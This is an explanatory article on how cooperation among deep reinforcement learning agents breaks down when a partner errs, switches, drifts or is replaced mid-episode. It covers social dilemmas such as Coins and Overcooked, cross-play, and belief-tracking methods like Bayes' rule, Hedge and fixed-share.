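# How cooperation learned by deep reinforcement learning breaks down when a partner changes during play

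## Background: how cooperating agents are trained and tested

Deep reinforcement learning trains software agents by trial and error, using a neural network to choose their actions. Researchers have used it to train agents that cooperate, for example by running a kitchen together in a video game or by leaving each other's coins alone even when taking them would earn a reward. Such agents often do well with the partners they trained with. But cooperation can break down when a partner makes a mistake, changes strategy, keeps learning or is replaced during a game, largely because the agents had no practice with a partner who changes. Here, a partner is any other agent or person in the same game as the agent under study, and a teammate is a partner who shares that agent's reward.

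### The agent

At each time step a reinforcement learning agent receives an observation, picks an action and gets back a number, the reward. Its policy, written π, is the rule that maps what it has observed to its next action, or more often to a probability for each action open to it. One run of the game from start to end is an episode. Training tries to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come in the episode, with later rewards counting for less:

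G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 at the start if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the agent has a slight reason to reach it sooner. One can also interpret 1 − γ as the chance that the game ends at the next step. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. The choice of γ matters for cooperation because the benefits of a partner's goodwill usually come later.

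Many algorithms work through a Q function. Q(s, a) is the return an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. Q-learning starts from rough guesses and corrects them after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available in that state, and α sets the size of the correction. The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a slightly better informed one. The agent takes the action with the highest Q value, except when it explores at random during training. In a small game the Q values fit in a table. A game played from screen images has far too many states for that, so a neural network computes the values, and training adjusts the network's weights (its internal numbers). "Deep" refers to the network's many layers.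 Other common algorithms, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and advantage actor-critic (A2C), adjust the policy directly and learn a value function to guide the adjustment.

### Memory and weights

A single frame of the video game Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving, so a network given only the current frame lacks information it needs to play. Hausknecht and Stone (2015) addressed this in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* by replacing one layer of a Q-network with a recurrent layer. A recurrent layer carries a set of numbers, the hidden state, from one time step to the next and updates it with each new observation. Their network received one frame at a time and still played well on a version of Pong that blanked the screen at random half the time.

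A recurrent agent stores what it has learned in its weights and its hidden state. The weights change only when the training algorithm updates them, gradually over many episodes. The hidden state changes at every step and normally resets when an episode ends.

A recurrent network can learn a surprising amount through its hidden state alone. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained a network on thousands of randomly generated slot-machine problems, in which each arm pays out with its own unknown probability, then tested it on new machines with its weights fixed. With five arms and 100 pulls, the network collected 78.7 payouts on average, compared with 78.3 for the Gittins index, a method that specialists designed for such problems, and 49.9 for random pulling. In the hardest setting, with 50 arms and 500 pulls, it collected 438.9, compared with 463.7 for the Gittins index. Duan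 and colleagues kept the hidden state through a series of attempts at one problem and cleared it when the problem changed. In research on partners, the memory usually lasts for a single episode.

A frozen agent is one whose weights no longer change. It may still adapt during an episode if it has a memory.

### Games for two players

The Markov game is the standard model of several agents acting at once. A two-player game consists of a set of states, a transition function, and a set of actions and a reward function for each player. The transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions. If players see only part of the state, an observation function determines what each one sees.

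The important difference from the single-agent case is that a player's expected return, given by the value function V₁(s, π₁, π₂), depends on both players' policies, as do its Q values. An estimate learned with one partner is therefore specific to that partner. Much of the research ignores this in training. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) had each of two learners treat the other as part of the environment, so each experienced the other's learning only as a slow change in how the environment behaved.

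In a fully cooperative game, both players receive the same reward, so neither gains by cheating and the difficulty is coordination. When each player sees only part of the state, the game is called a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* that a teammate's mistakes are harder on an agent than an opponent's. When one player's gain is the other's loss, an opponent's mistake can only help the agent, whereas a teammate's mistake lowers the reward for both players, most of all when the agent's plan relied on the teammate getting it right.

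A social dilemma is a game in which each player gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate. The prisoner's dilemma is the simplest. Each player chooses to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice, and Leibo and colleagues use these payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Player defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

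A player who defects earns 4 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects, so defecting earns more either way. If both players reason this way, each earns 1, when each could have earned 3 if both had cooperated.

The general definition uses four payoffs. R is the reward for mutual cooperation, P the punishment for mutual defection, T the temptation to defect on a cooperator, and S the "sucker" payoff for cooperating with a defector. A game is a social dilemma when R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and when players have at least one of two motives to defect, greed (T > R) or fear (P > S). The condition 2R > T + S ensures that players earn more by cooperating steadily than by taking turns exploiting each other. The prisoner's dilemma involves both greed and fear. The Stag Hunt, another standard game, involves only fear, so a player who trusts the partner to cooperate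 has no reason to defect.

Repeating the game changes the incentives, since a player can respond to a defection in later rounds. The best-known strategy for the iterated prisoner's dilemma is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) argue that tit-for-tat loses little to a defector, earns the full cooperative payoff with other conditional cooperators, and is simple enough that a partner can see that cooperating is the best reply.

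They also call tit-for-tat error-correcting, but it corrects errors only with some partners. If tit-for-tat defects once by accident against a player who always cooperates, cooperation resumes in the next round. If both players use tit-for-tat, each copies the other's last move, so one accidental defection sets off alternating defections that nothing in the rule stops. The players then average 2 points a round instead of 3.

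A reciprocator is an agent that cooperates with cooperators and withdraws cooperation from defectors, so it needs some record of what its partner did. A tit-for-tat player only has to remember one round. Lerer and Peysakhovich observe that a memoryless agent cannot sustain cooperation when the current screen contains no evidence of the partner's past behaviour. Even agents with memory may well learn to always defect, because mutual defection is still an equilibrium.

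### Cooperation as a pattern of behaviour, and the test games

In matrix games such as the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating is a single action. In other games no single action counts as cooperation, so Leibo and colleagues proposed the sequential social dilemma. It consists of a Markov game and two separate sets of policies, one cooperating and one defecting. When policies from the two sets play against each other, their long-run payoffs must satisfy the inequalities above. Cooperation is therefore a property of a whole course of behaviour, and it comes in degrees.

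Leibo and colleagues' main example was Fruit Gathering, a game in which two players collect apples worth 1 point each. The apples grow back after a delay. Each player can also fire a beam that temporarily removes the other from the game after two hits. Firing earns no points, but removing the other player leaves all the apples to the shooter. Leibo and colleagues measured aggression by how often a player used the beam. Agents that trained where apples were scarce and removal lasted long became aggressive, while those that trained where apples were plentiful were much more peaceful. Matching the two kinds of agents produced a payoff table with the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. The researcher still has to decide how much beam use counts as defection, and some policies fall between cooperation and defection.

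Coins is a simpler dilemma. Two players, each assigned a colour, move on a five-by-five grid where coins of both colours appear. A player earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the partner's colour, the partner loses 2 points, so the pair loses a point overall.

In Level-Based Foraging, each agent and food item on a grid has a numerical level. Agents next to a food item can collect it if their levels add up to at least the item's level, and they split the reward in proportion to their levels. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a typical version with two agents, five food items, a nine-by-nine grid and at most 50 steps. The agents compete for low-level items and need each other to collect high-level ones. *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) includes a fully cooperative variant in which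 every item has a level high enough that all the agents are needed to collect it.

Overcooked, which Carroll and colleagues adapted from a commercial video game, is fully cooperative. Players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Each delivery earns every player 20 points. The challenge depends on the kitchen. In a cramped one, players mostly have to avoid colliding, while in another, a counter divides them and neither can finish a soup alone.

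### Whom the agent trains with

Most agents learn in self-play, where they play with copies of themselves or with other agents that are learning at the same time. In a fully cooperative game, self-play searches for the pair of policies that earns the most reward together. In a social dilemma, the result depends on whose reward each agent learns to maximise. When Lerer and Peysakhovich trained pairs of agents in the game Coins only on their own points, both players learned to grab every coin and finished with about 2 points each per game. Pairs trained on the sum of both players' points left each other's coins alone and finished with about 68.

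Even in a fully cooperative game, agents that score highly in self-play can do badly with partners they did not train with. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers without conferring, and score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. A pair trained in self-play settles on one of the nine and scores 1 point every time. A second pair, trained separately, also settles on one of the nine, but not necessarily the same one. If a player from the first pair is then matched with a player from the second, they choose the same lever one time in nine, for an expected score of 0.11 points. They would score 0.9 if both chose the tenth lever, the only one that stands out.

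Cross-play tests how well agents coordinate with partners they did not train with. The experimenter trains several pairs in separate runs, then pairs the first player from each run with the second player from every run and records the scores in a square table. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) defines the self-play score as the average along the table's diagonal, where partners trained together, and the cross-play score as the average of all other entries. In the lever game, the self-play score is 1 and the cross-play score is roughly 0.11. A large gap means that the agents rely on pair-specific conventions, which are ways of coordinating that work only between agents that learned them together.

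The separate runs usually share the same code and differ only in their random seeds, so they might be poor stand-ins for real strangers. Wolski and colleagues checked this with 11 implementations of one training method in the card game Yokai. Agents scored 4.89 on average with strangers from the same implementation and 4.85 with strangers from a different one, which suggests that runs of the same code are adequate stand-ins, at least for this game and method. However, cross-play keeps the same partners throughout the game, so a good score shows that an agent can work with a stranger, but not how it would cope if its partner changed partway through.

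The usual remedy for narrow training is to train agents with more varied partners. Carroll and colleagues tested population-based training, in which a group of agents learns by playing together in pairs. Copies of the best agents, with slightly altered training settings, periodically replace the worst. The agents still resemble one another because they all use the same learning algorithm and train with their own group.

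Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents with a more varied pool of partners in a 100-round iterated prisoner's dilemma. The agents played half their episodes with another learning agent and half with a fixed strategy drawn at random. Each fixed strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Tit-for-tat, for example, cooperates with probability 1 in the first round and after any round in which the partner cooperated, and with probability 0 otherwise. The agents were given no label identifying their partner, so they had to infer which one they faced from the play.

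In tests against particular fixed strategies, an agent that Weis and colleagues had trained only on the random strategies switched to the best reply within a single episode. This is adaptation by memory, in which the history of the episode changes what the policy does while the weights stay the same. An agent can also adapt through further training, in which the new partner's behaviour gradually changes the weights. That can take thousands of episodes, which is far too slow to help in the game in which the partner changed. A frozen agent without memory cannot adapt in either way, and can respond to its partner only through what it observes at that moment.

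## The ways a partner can change during play

Researchers call almost any partner whose behaviour changes over time "non-stationary". This section separates four cases, because a response that suits one can be wrong for another. For example, an agent that readily forgives an accidental defection will be slow to protect itself from a partner that has started defecting permanently.

In all four cases the rules of the game stay the same, but the actions of the focal agent (the trained agent being tested) lead to different results. *Adapting to Changes in Agent Behavior via Finite-Depth Policy Sensitivity* (2026) represents this with a parameter κ that describes the partner's behaviour, such as how aggressive it is. The next state depends on both players' actions, so each value of κ amounts to a different environment for the focal agent.

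### Four kinds of change

An isolated error is a single action that departs from the partner's policy without any change in the policy itself. Sarratt and Jhala (2015), in *RAPID*, built errors into Cops and Robbers, a maze game in which two "cops" catch a robber by standing on its square at the same time. The cop under study had a teammate that took the shortest path to its chosen robber, but with 10% noise in its actions, so a step off that path did not prove that the teammate had picked a new target.

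In a partner switch, the same partner abruptly changes from one policy to another. In Sarratt and Jhala's study, some teammates changed targets once, on the eighth turn, and others changed at random times.

Partner drift is gradual. Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*, define slow adaptation by a limit on how far the partner's policy can move in one step:

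d(πₜ₊₁, πₜ) < ε

Here d is a distance between policies and ε is a small number. One suggested distance compares the two policies' action probabilities in every state and averages the result. It runs from 0 for identical policies to 1 for policies that never choose the same action. With ε = 0.01, a partner would need more than 100 steps to go from always cooperating to always defecting. If the partner is a neural network that is still training, the drift comes from changes in its weights.

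In partner replacement, a different agent takes the partner's place. The new agent usually has a different policy and may have different abilities. In Level-Based Foraging, a pair that could collect a high-level item may be unable to do so after a weaker partner takes over. The new agent also has no memory of the episode so far, so it cannot punish the focal agent for an earlier defection, as a partner that had only switched policy could.

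| | What changes | When | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Isolated error** | One action | At a single step | Policy, weights and identity |
| **Partner switch** | Policy (for a network, usually a different set of weights) | At once, and it lasts | Identity and, usually, memory of the episode |
| **Partner drift** | Policy, a little at a time (for a learning network, its weights) | Over many steps | Identity and memory |
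| **Partner replacement** | Identity, and usually policy, memory and abilities | At once, and it lasts | The current state of the game |

The experimenter decides whether to tell the focal agent about the change. Usually the agent is not told and has to infer what happened from its observations, although it may be able to see that its partner has been replaced if the new one looks different. Sarratt and Jhala also tested a "limited oracle", an agent that knew its teammate's true target at every turn but not when the next switch would come. Even this agent committed too early to a poor plan in two of the five mazes.

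### The open Dec-POMDP

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Teammate Adaptation in the Presence of Sudden Policy Change*, proposed a formal model of change within an episode, the open Dec-POMDP. It extends the ordinary Dec-POMDP for cooperative games. Its ingredients are

⟨N, N̄, S, A, Ā, P, Ω, O, R, U, γ⟩

N is the set of controlled agents, which the experimenter trains, and N̄ is the pool of uncontrolled teammates. A and Ā are their respective action sets. S is the set of states, P the transition function, Ω the set of possible observations, O the observation function, R the shared reward and γ the discount factor. U is a probability distribution over the waiting time between changes.

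At the start of an episode, some teammates from the pool join the controlled agents, and the environment draws a waiting time u₀ from U. The waiting time falls by 1 at each step. When it reaches zero, a new set of teammates replaces the old one mid-episode, and the environment draws a new waiting time. The number of teammates may change too. The controlled agents try to maximise the shared return without knowing the teammates' policies, and each relies only on its own past observations and actions.

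In Zhang and colleagues' version of Level-Based Foraging, an episode lasts at most 25 steps, and the main setting draws the wait before each change uniformly from 5, 6, 7 or 8 steps. A full-length episode so contains three or four changes. Two controlled agents stay for the whole episode and play alongside one or two teammates.

Taken literally, the model describes replacement, since a new set of teammates takes over. It can also describe a partner switch, because a familiar teammate with a new policy can count as a new member of the pool. In the predator-prey game that Zhang and colleagues used, one uncontrolled predator hunts alongside two controlled ones and suddenly changes its policy.

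The teammates stay the same until the waiting time runs out, so the model has no gradual drift. The timing of changes also doesn't depend on what the controlled agents do, so the model can't represent a partner who changes strategy because the focal agent keeps getting in the way. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) uses a more general model, the hidden-parameter Markov decision process. A hidden parameter z represents the partner's strategy, and a separate transition function governs how z changes during the episode, given the state and both players' actions. The partner's strategy can therefore change suddenly, drift, or respond to the focal agent. If z is constant, the model reduces to an ordinary decision process with a fixed partner.

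### Strangers, and changes between episodes

Cross-play also pairs an agent with an unfamiliar partner, but does so from the first step, when the agent's memory is empty and the game is in its normal starting position.

In other experiments, the partner changes only between episodes, and the agent adapts either by updating its weights or by using its memory. In *MEAL* (2025), one agent trained with eight frozen Overcooked partners in turn, for 100 million steps each. This gave its weights ample time to adapt, but with plain continued training, the agent forgot much of what it had learned whenever a partner was replaced. In *Fast Peer Adaptation with Context-aware Exploration* (2024), the agent instead used a memory that lasted for ten episodes of a version of Overcooked. Its partners changed without notice after the fifth episode. The agent detected the change from its rewards, cleared its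 memory and began exploring again. Its success rate was 0.435, compared with 0.553 when the partners stayed the same.

Partners can also adjust between episodes in response to the focal agent. In *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (2020), for example, a hockey-playing robot aims away from wherever the focal agent last blocked. *RILI* (2022) also changes the rule by which the partner adjusts, without telling the focal agent. *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL* (2020) measures such slow change by counting the combinations of time step and state in which the partner's new policy acts differently from its old one.

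Sarratt and Jhala tested planning agents with teammates who switched targets mid-game. Eight years later, Zhang and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had explored sudden changes in teammates' policies within an episode. They may be right if the claim is limited to agents trained by deep reinforcement learning.

### What a mid-episode change adds

When a partner changes partway through an episode, the focal agent's memory is full of evidence about the old partner, which can slow adaptation. Sarratt and Jhala's baseline agent, for example, tracked the probability that its teammate was chasing each robber. After every move, it multiplied the probability of each robber that the move did not fit by 1/e, or about 0.37, and rescaled the probabilities to add up to 1. If two robbers are equally likely at first and ten moves in a row fit only robber A, the odds on A become e¹⁰ to 1,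 or about 22,000 to 1. If the teammate then turns to robber B, it takes ten moves that fit only B to bring the odds back to even. The agent therefore takes longer to detect a switch when the teammate's earlier behavior was more consistent.

With teammates who switched once, this agent needed between 5 and 19 observations on average, depending on the maze, before it ranked the true target first. To shorten this delay, Sarratt and Jhala blended every update with the original even odds, so that no target became too unlikely to recover. This cut the delay from 5 observations to 1 in one maze, and the modified agent was significantly faster in six of ten comparisons. But an agent that reacts quickly to switches can also overreact to errors. With a teammate who never switched, the modified agent was less accurate in one maze, identifying the target on 34% of steps against the original agent's 40%,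 though it was more accurate in two others.

Trained agents can have the same trouble. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* describes an experiment that replaced an agent's Overcooked partner halfway through the episode, at step 1,200. One version of the agent used an updating method that did not account for switches. It failed to revise its belief about the partner, so it earned less in the second half.

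The old partner also leaves behind a game state that the focal agent would not meet at the start of an episode. In Overcooked, this might be a pot with two onions or a dish on the wrong side of a counter. Zhang and colleagues illustrate a case from foraging in which two controlled agents and a teammate were closing in on a food item when the teammate walked away. The controlled agents were left near food they could not collect, and they had to move down the grid to work with another teammate. Experiments that change the partner between episodes can reproduce the problem of outdated memory but not this one, because each new episode resets the game.

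A partner may also change course while an agent is partway through a plan, so that the plan no longer makes sense. Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, report that agents built on large language models often continue with outdated plans long after a teammate has visibly changed course. An agent can correctly estimate what its partner is doing and still act in a way that does not fit, and they measure how often this happens.

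### Hard cases

These definitions depend on what counts as a policy. *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity* (2022) treats a policy as a function of everything the agent has observed and done so far in the episode. By that definition, a tit-for-tat player who starts defecting because the other player just defected has changed its actions but not its policy, which is still to copy the other player's last move. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues also class tit-for-tat as stationary, because it depends on past actions and not on the round number.

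The focal agent may be unable to tell from a partner's latest move whether the partner has switched strategy or is reacting under the same one, yet the two cases require opposite responses. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating with a tit-for-tat player who has just defected slightly lowers the agent's score for one round, then restores 3 points a round. Cooperating with a partner who has switched to permanent defection earns 0 every round.

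*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) describes less forgiving partners, who cooperate until others have defected on them twice and then defect. Their retaliation can spread until all of these partners are defecting, although none has changed its policy.

A partner that changes on a fixed schedule, such as alternating between ten rounds of cooperation and ten of defection, is harder to classify. Its policy never changes if it is treated as a function of the whole history, because the length of the history gives the round number. By Hernandez-Leal and colleagues' criterion, the partner is non-stationary because its behaviour depends on the round number. To an agent that remembers only the last round or two, it looks like a partner that changes without warning.

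Hernandez-Leal and colleagues describe a partner at two levels. A policy-generating function τ takes the history and returns the policy π that the partner follows at that moment. If a partner does not adapt, τ returns the same π whatever has happened. They separate τ from π because a partner that learns by a fixed algorithm is also, in a sense, following one fixed rule that turns its history into actions. If the definition of a policy were broad enough to include that rule, even a learning partner would never change.

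A partner's policy can be defined to include its rule for responding to the other player's moves, but not a timetable or training algorithm that replaces one such rule with another. Under this definition, tit-for-tat has one policy, while the moody partner has two and switches between them every ten rounds. The switches need not cause harm, since an agent that trained with this partner could learn to count the rounds.

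A human who has played for an hour may tire, slowing down and making more slips without learning anything. This is still drift, because drift is defined by the size of the steps, whatever their cause. The cause still matters for the focal agent, which can influence a partner who is learning from its behaviour but can do little about one who is tired.

Tiredness can also be part of the game. In the predator-prey games of *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), players can run at top speed only for a limited time, and a coloured bar above each player's head shows when its stamina has run out. When a predator slows down for this reason, the state of the game has changed, but the predator has not drifted. Everyone can see the change, and a fixed policy can take it into account.

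### Collapse and temporary dips

Some loss of cooperation is often unavoidable after a partner changes, because the focal agent needs time to notice the change and respond. The loss is a temporary dip if cooperation then returns to the level the new partner makes possible, and a collapse if it stays below that level.

A drop in the focal agent's earnings from what it made with its old partner does not by itself show that cooperation has collapsed. If a tit-for-tat partner switches to permanent defection, the focal agent's best response is to defect too, and its earnings fall from 3 points a round to 1 and stay there. This is not a collapse in the sense used here, because the new policy makes mutual cooperation impossible. It is a collapse when a single error sets off alternating defections between two tit-for-tat players, because full cooperation is still possible and neither player has changed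 its policy.

To tell a temporary dip from a collapse, an experimenter needs to know what return the agent can get with the new partner. *CooT* (2025) changed an Overcooked partner between episodes and counted how many episodes the agent took to reach the return it would have got with the new partner had there been no switch. It took 3.67 episodes on average and never more than six, so these were dips. When the partner changes within an episode, a fairer comparison is a game that starts with the new partner from the state the old partner left. Otherwise, the comparison counts the old partner's unfinished work against the agent.

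The result also depends on how long the agent has between changes. An agent that needs 10 steps to adjust will never recover if its teammates change every 5 to 8 steps, as they do in Zhang and colleagues' foraging game. With longer gaps between changes, its performance would only dip temporarily.

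## The assumption that a partner stays the same

An agent with a memory could in principle notice that its partner has changed and respond within a few steps. A common explanation for why many agents respond late, or never, is that their training gave them no reason to expect a change. This is implicit partner stationarity: the unstated assumption, built into training or architecture, that a partner's policy stays fixed for the whole episode. The explanation has four premises:

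1. Training draws one partner for each episode and keeps it fixed.
2. The policy that scores best under this training works out which partner it has and treats the answer as permanent.
3. Evidence about a permanent partner accumulates without limit.
4. After a switch, new evidence must cancel the old before the agent changes its behaviour.

If all four premises are true, an agent that has spent longer with its old partner will take longer to adjust to a new one. The second is the most doubtful, because a network trained by trial and error may fall well short of the best policy.

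### One partner per episode

Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, write out the usual training objective. The partner has hidden traits z, such as how quickly it does each kitchen task in Overcooked. Training looks for the policy π that achieves

max over π of E_z E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The outer average, E_z, is over partners drawn from a distribution p(z). The inner average is over the ways an episode can unfold with that partner. The environment draws z once, at the start of the episode, and the partner's policy is frozen.

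Ad hoc teamwork is the study of agents that must cooperate with unfamiliar teammates without prior coordination. Many of its methods sort teammates into types, and *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) notes that these methods typically assume a teammate's type never changes. In research on single agents, most methods that infer a hidden condition, such as the terrain under a robot, likewise assume that it stays the same for the whole episode, according to *An Adaptive Deep RL Method for Non-Stationary Environments with Piecewise Stable Context* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2022).

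Agents trained this way can depend heavily on their partner's behavior staying the same. In *NestRL* (2026), the comparison agents succeeded about 95% of the time with partners that did not adapt, but did significantly worse with partners that adapted to them.

However, the formula does not require a constant partner. The hidden trait z could also be a timetable, such as "fast for 100 steps, then slow". If p(z) included such partners, the same objective would reward an agent for watching for the change. The objective in *Deep Interactive Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Learning* (Zintgraf, Devlin and colleagues, 2021) already allows partners whose actions depend on the game's full history so far. The assumption therefore comes mainly from the choice of training partners.

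In one experiment, Mon-Williams and colleagues changed the partner's speeds during half the training episodes, at a random point between 30% and 70% of the way through. The agent could tell its partner which task to work on. In the test, the partner began fast at preparing ingredients and slow at serving, then swapped these strengths at step 300 of 600. After the swap, the agent moved its partner mostly to serving, and soup production rose again in all three kitchens tested. The experiment compared these episodes with ones that had no switch, not with an agent trained without switches, so it shows that a recurrent agent trained with switches can recover, but not that it needed such training to do so.

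### What the best policy infers

Since the agent is not told z, it has to infer it from the partner's behaviour. An ideal agent would hold a belief b(z), a probability for each possible partner, and update it by Bayes' rule after every action a that the partner takes:

new b(z) ∝ b(z) × P(a | z)

P(a | z) is the probability that a partner of type z would take action a in that situation, and ∝ means that the agent rescales the results to add up to 1. Because the rule only multiplies by these probabilities, an action from 50 steps ago counts as much as the latest one. This is correct if the partner stays the same, because old actions are then as informative as recent ones.

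A Bayes-optimal policy earns the most reward on average, given its uncertainty about the partner. It investigates its partner only when the information is worth the reward it gives up to get it. Zintgraf and colleagues illustrate this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, each gets 1 point. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0 and the other gets 8. If neither swerves, each loses 1 point. The partner played one of three versions of tit-for-tat, which swerve after the agent has swerved once, twice or three times in a row.

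The best policy for the 13-round game is to keep swerving until the partner swerves too, which reveals the partner's version. From then on, the agent swerves just often enough to make the partner swerve, and goes straight on that round to collect 8 points. The researchers' agent, MeLIBA, learned this policy. If the partner never changes, an agent that keeps probing after it knows the version would lose points and learn nothing new. The usual objective can therefore discourage an agent from looking for changes, as well as making it slow to recognize them.

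### How long a belief takes to reverse

Suppose a partner is one of two types. At each step, a type 1 partner takes action a with probability 0.8, and a type 2 partner takes it with probability 0.2. The agent starts with even odds on the two types. The odds on type 1 quadruple each time the partner takes action a, because 0.8/0.2 = 4, and fall to a quarter of their previous value each time it does something else.

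It is easier to work with the logarithm of the odds, which goes up by ln 4 ≈ 1.39 with each a and down by the same amount otherwise. With a type 1 partner, the average change per step is

0.8 × 1.39 − 0.2 × 1.39 ≈ 0.83

After 50 steps the log-odds average about 41.6, or odds of about 10¹⁸ to 1. If the partner then switches to type 2, the log-odds fall by an average of 0.83 a step, so they take about 50 more steps to return to zero, where the two types are equally likely. If the partner switched after 200 steps instead, the return to zero would take about 200 more.

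It makes sense for the agent to change course at even odds only if both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. Suppose instead that misjudging a type 2 partner is so harmful that the agent should change course once there is a 1% chance that the partner is type 2. The log-odds then have to fall only to ln 99 ≈ 4.6, but this still takes about 45 steps. When the agent's belief is this extreme, the payoffs have little effect on the delay.

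The problem is worse if one of the types never takes a certain action. Seeing that action once reduces the type's probability to zero, and no later evidence can raise it, because zero times anything is zero. Mirsky and colleagues point out that an agent may be unable to recover if its teammate then changes to that type. Besides blending beliefs with their starting values, as Sarratt and Jhala did, they describe using a separate detector to look for the moment of change.

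The length of the delay also depends on how much the agent has seen. In *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026), an agent tracked the probabilities of different combinations of abilities its partner might have. When the partner changed type after only five tasks, the agent dropped its old belief and settled on the new abilities. Five tasks may have been too few to form a belief that was hard to reverse.

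### Hedge and fixed-share

Two algorithms from online learning make the difference between a static and a switching partner precise. Both keep a weight for each hypothesis about the partner. After every observation, Hedge multiplies each weight by exp(−ηℓ) and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. The loss ℓ measures how badly the hypothesis predicted the partner's action, and η is a learning rate. If η = 1 and ℓ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the hypothesis assigned to the action, Hedge is Bayes' rule.

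A lower learning rate makes Hedge change its weights less at each step but doesn't shorten the delay. With η = 0.2, the log-odds in the example would reach only 8.3 after 50 steps. But the evidence for the new type would also count for a fifth as much, so the return to even odds would still take 50 steps.

Fixed-share adds a step to Hedge. After each update, it takes a fraction α of the total weight and divides it equally among the K hypotheses:

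w ← (1 − α)w + α/K

With two types and α = 0.05, each type's probability is always between 0.025 and 0.975, so the log-odds never exceed ln(0.975/0.025) ≈ 3.7, however long the first partner stays. After the partner changes, evidence that shifts the log-odds by 0.83 a step returns the agent to even odds in four or five steps instead of 50.

But this also makes the agent easier to mislead. Even when it is as sure of type 1 as it can be, three unexpected actions in a row make it consider type 2 more likely. A type 1 partner has a 0.8% chance of doing this in any given three steps, so in a long episode the agent will occasionally conclude that its partner has changed when it has not. The agent also can never be confident enough for the high-stakes case above, because it always gives type 2 a probability of at least 2.5%.

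The two algorithms also have different guarantees. Hedge limits static regret, which is how much worse the agent does than if it had used the single best hypothesis throughout. Suppose a partner is type 1 for 50 steps and type 2 for the next 50. Each hypothesis is right half the time, so an agent that assumes the partner is type 1 for all 100 steps has almost no static regret, even though it missed the switch.

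Fixed-share limits tracking regret, which compares the agent with the best sequence of hypotheses. If the best sequence divides an episode into m stretches I₁, …, I_m and uses hypothesis u_j in stretch I_j, then

tracking regret = Σₜ fₜ(xₜ) − Σⱼ Σ_{t in Iⱼ} fₜ(uⱼ)

where xₜ is the agent's choice at step t and fₜ is the loss at that step. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* gives the bound for a well-chosen α. Over T steps with N hypotheses, tracking regret grows at most in proportion to

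√(T(m ln N + m ln(T/m)))

If the partner switches only a few times, the average regret per step shrinks as the episode gets longer. When the loss measures errors in predicting the partner, low regret does not directly limit how much reward the agent loses, because some wrong predictions are harmless and others ruin a plan.

Another solution is to estimate when the last change happened and ignore everything before it. Chen and colleagues developed SeCBAD, which does this by estimating how long the current conditions have lasted. They tested it on a four-by-five grid in which one hidden square gave a reward more often than the others and occasionally moved. To isolate the effect of the belief update, they had SeCBAD and an ordinary updating rule follow the same path. The ordinary rule took more steps to detect a move because it first had to correct its old belief, as the fourth premise implies.

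### The partner switch in Overcooked

TALENTS, the method introduced in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, uses fixed-share to track a partner's strategy in a modified version of Overcooked. Its training has three stages:

- A network learns from recorded games to compress 50 steps of a player's behaviour into eight numbers, and to predict the player's next 50 actions from them.
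- A clustering algorithm groups these summaries into distinct strategies, of which it found 11 in one kitchen.
- A second network, the cooperator, trains with simulated partners that follow these strategies, and is told which strategy its partner is using.

During a test game, the cooperator must infer its partner's strategy from the partner's actions. The system uses each strategy to predict the partner's next action, compares the predictions with what the partner does, and updates the weights by fixed-share. The cooperator then plays its learned response to the strategy with the highest weight. The researchers set α to 0.4, much higher than in the example above. With this α and 11 strategies, no weight can exceed 0.64, and the estimate depends mainly on the partner's most recent actions.

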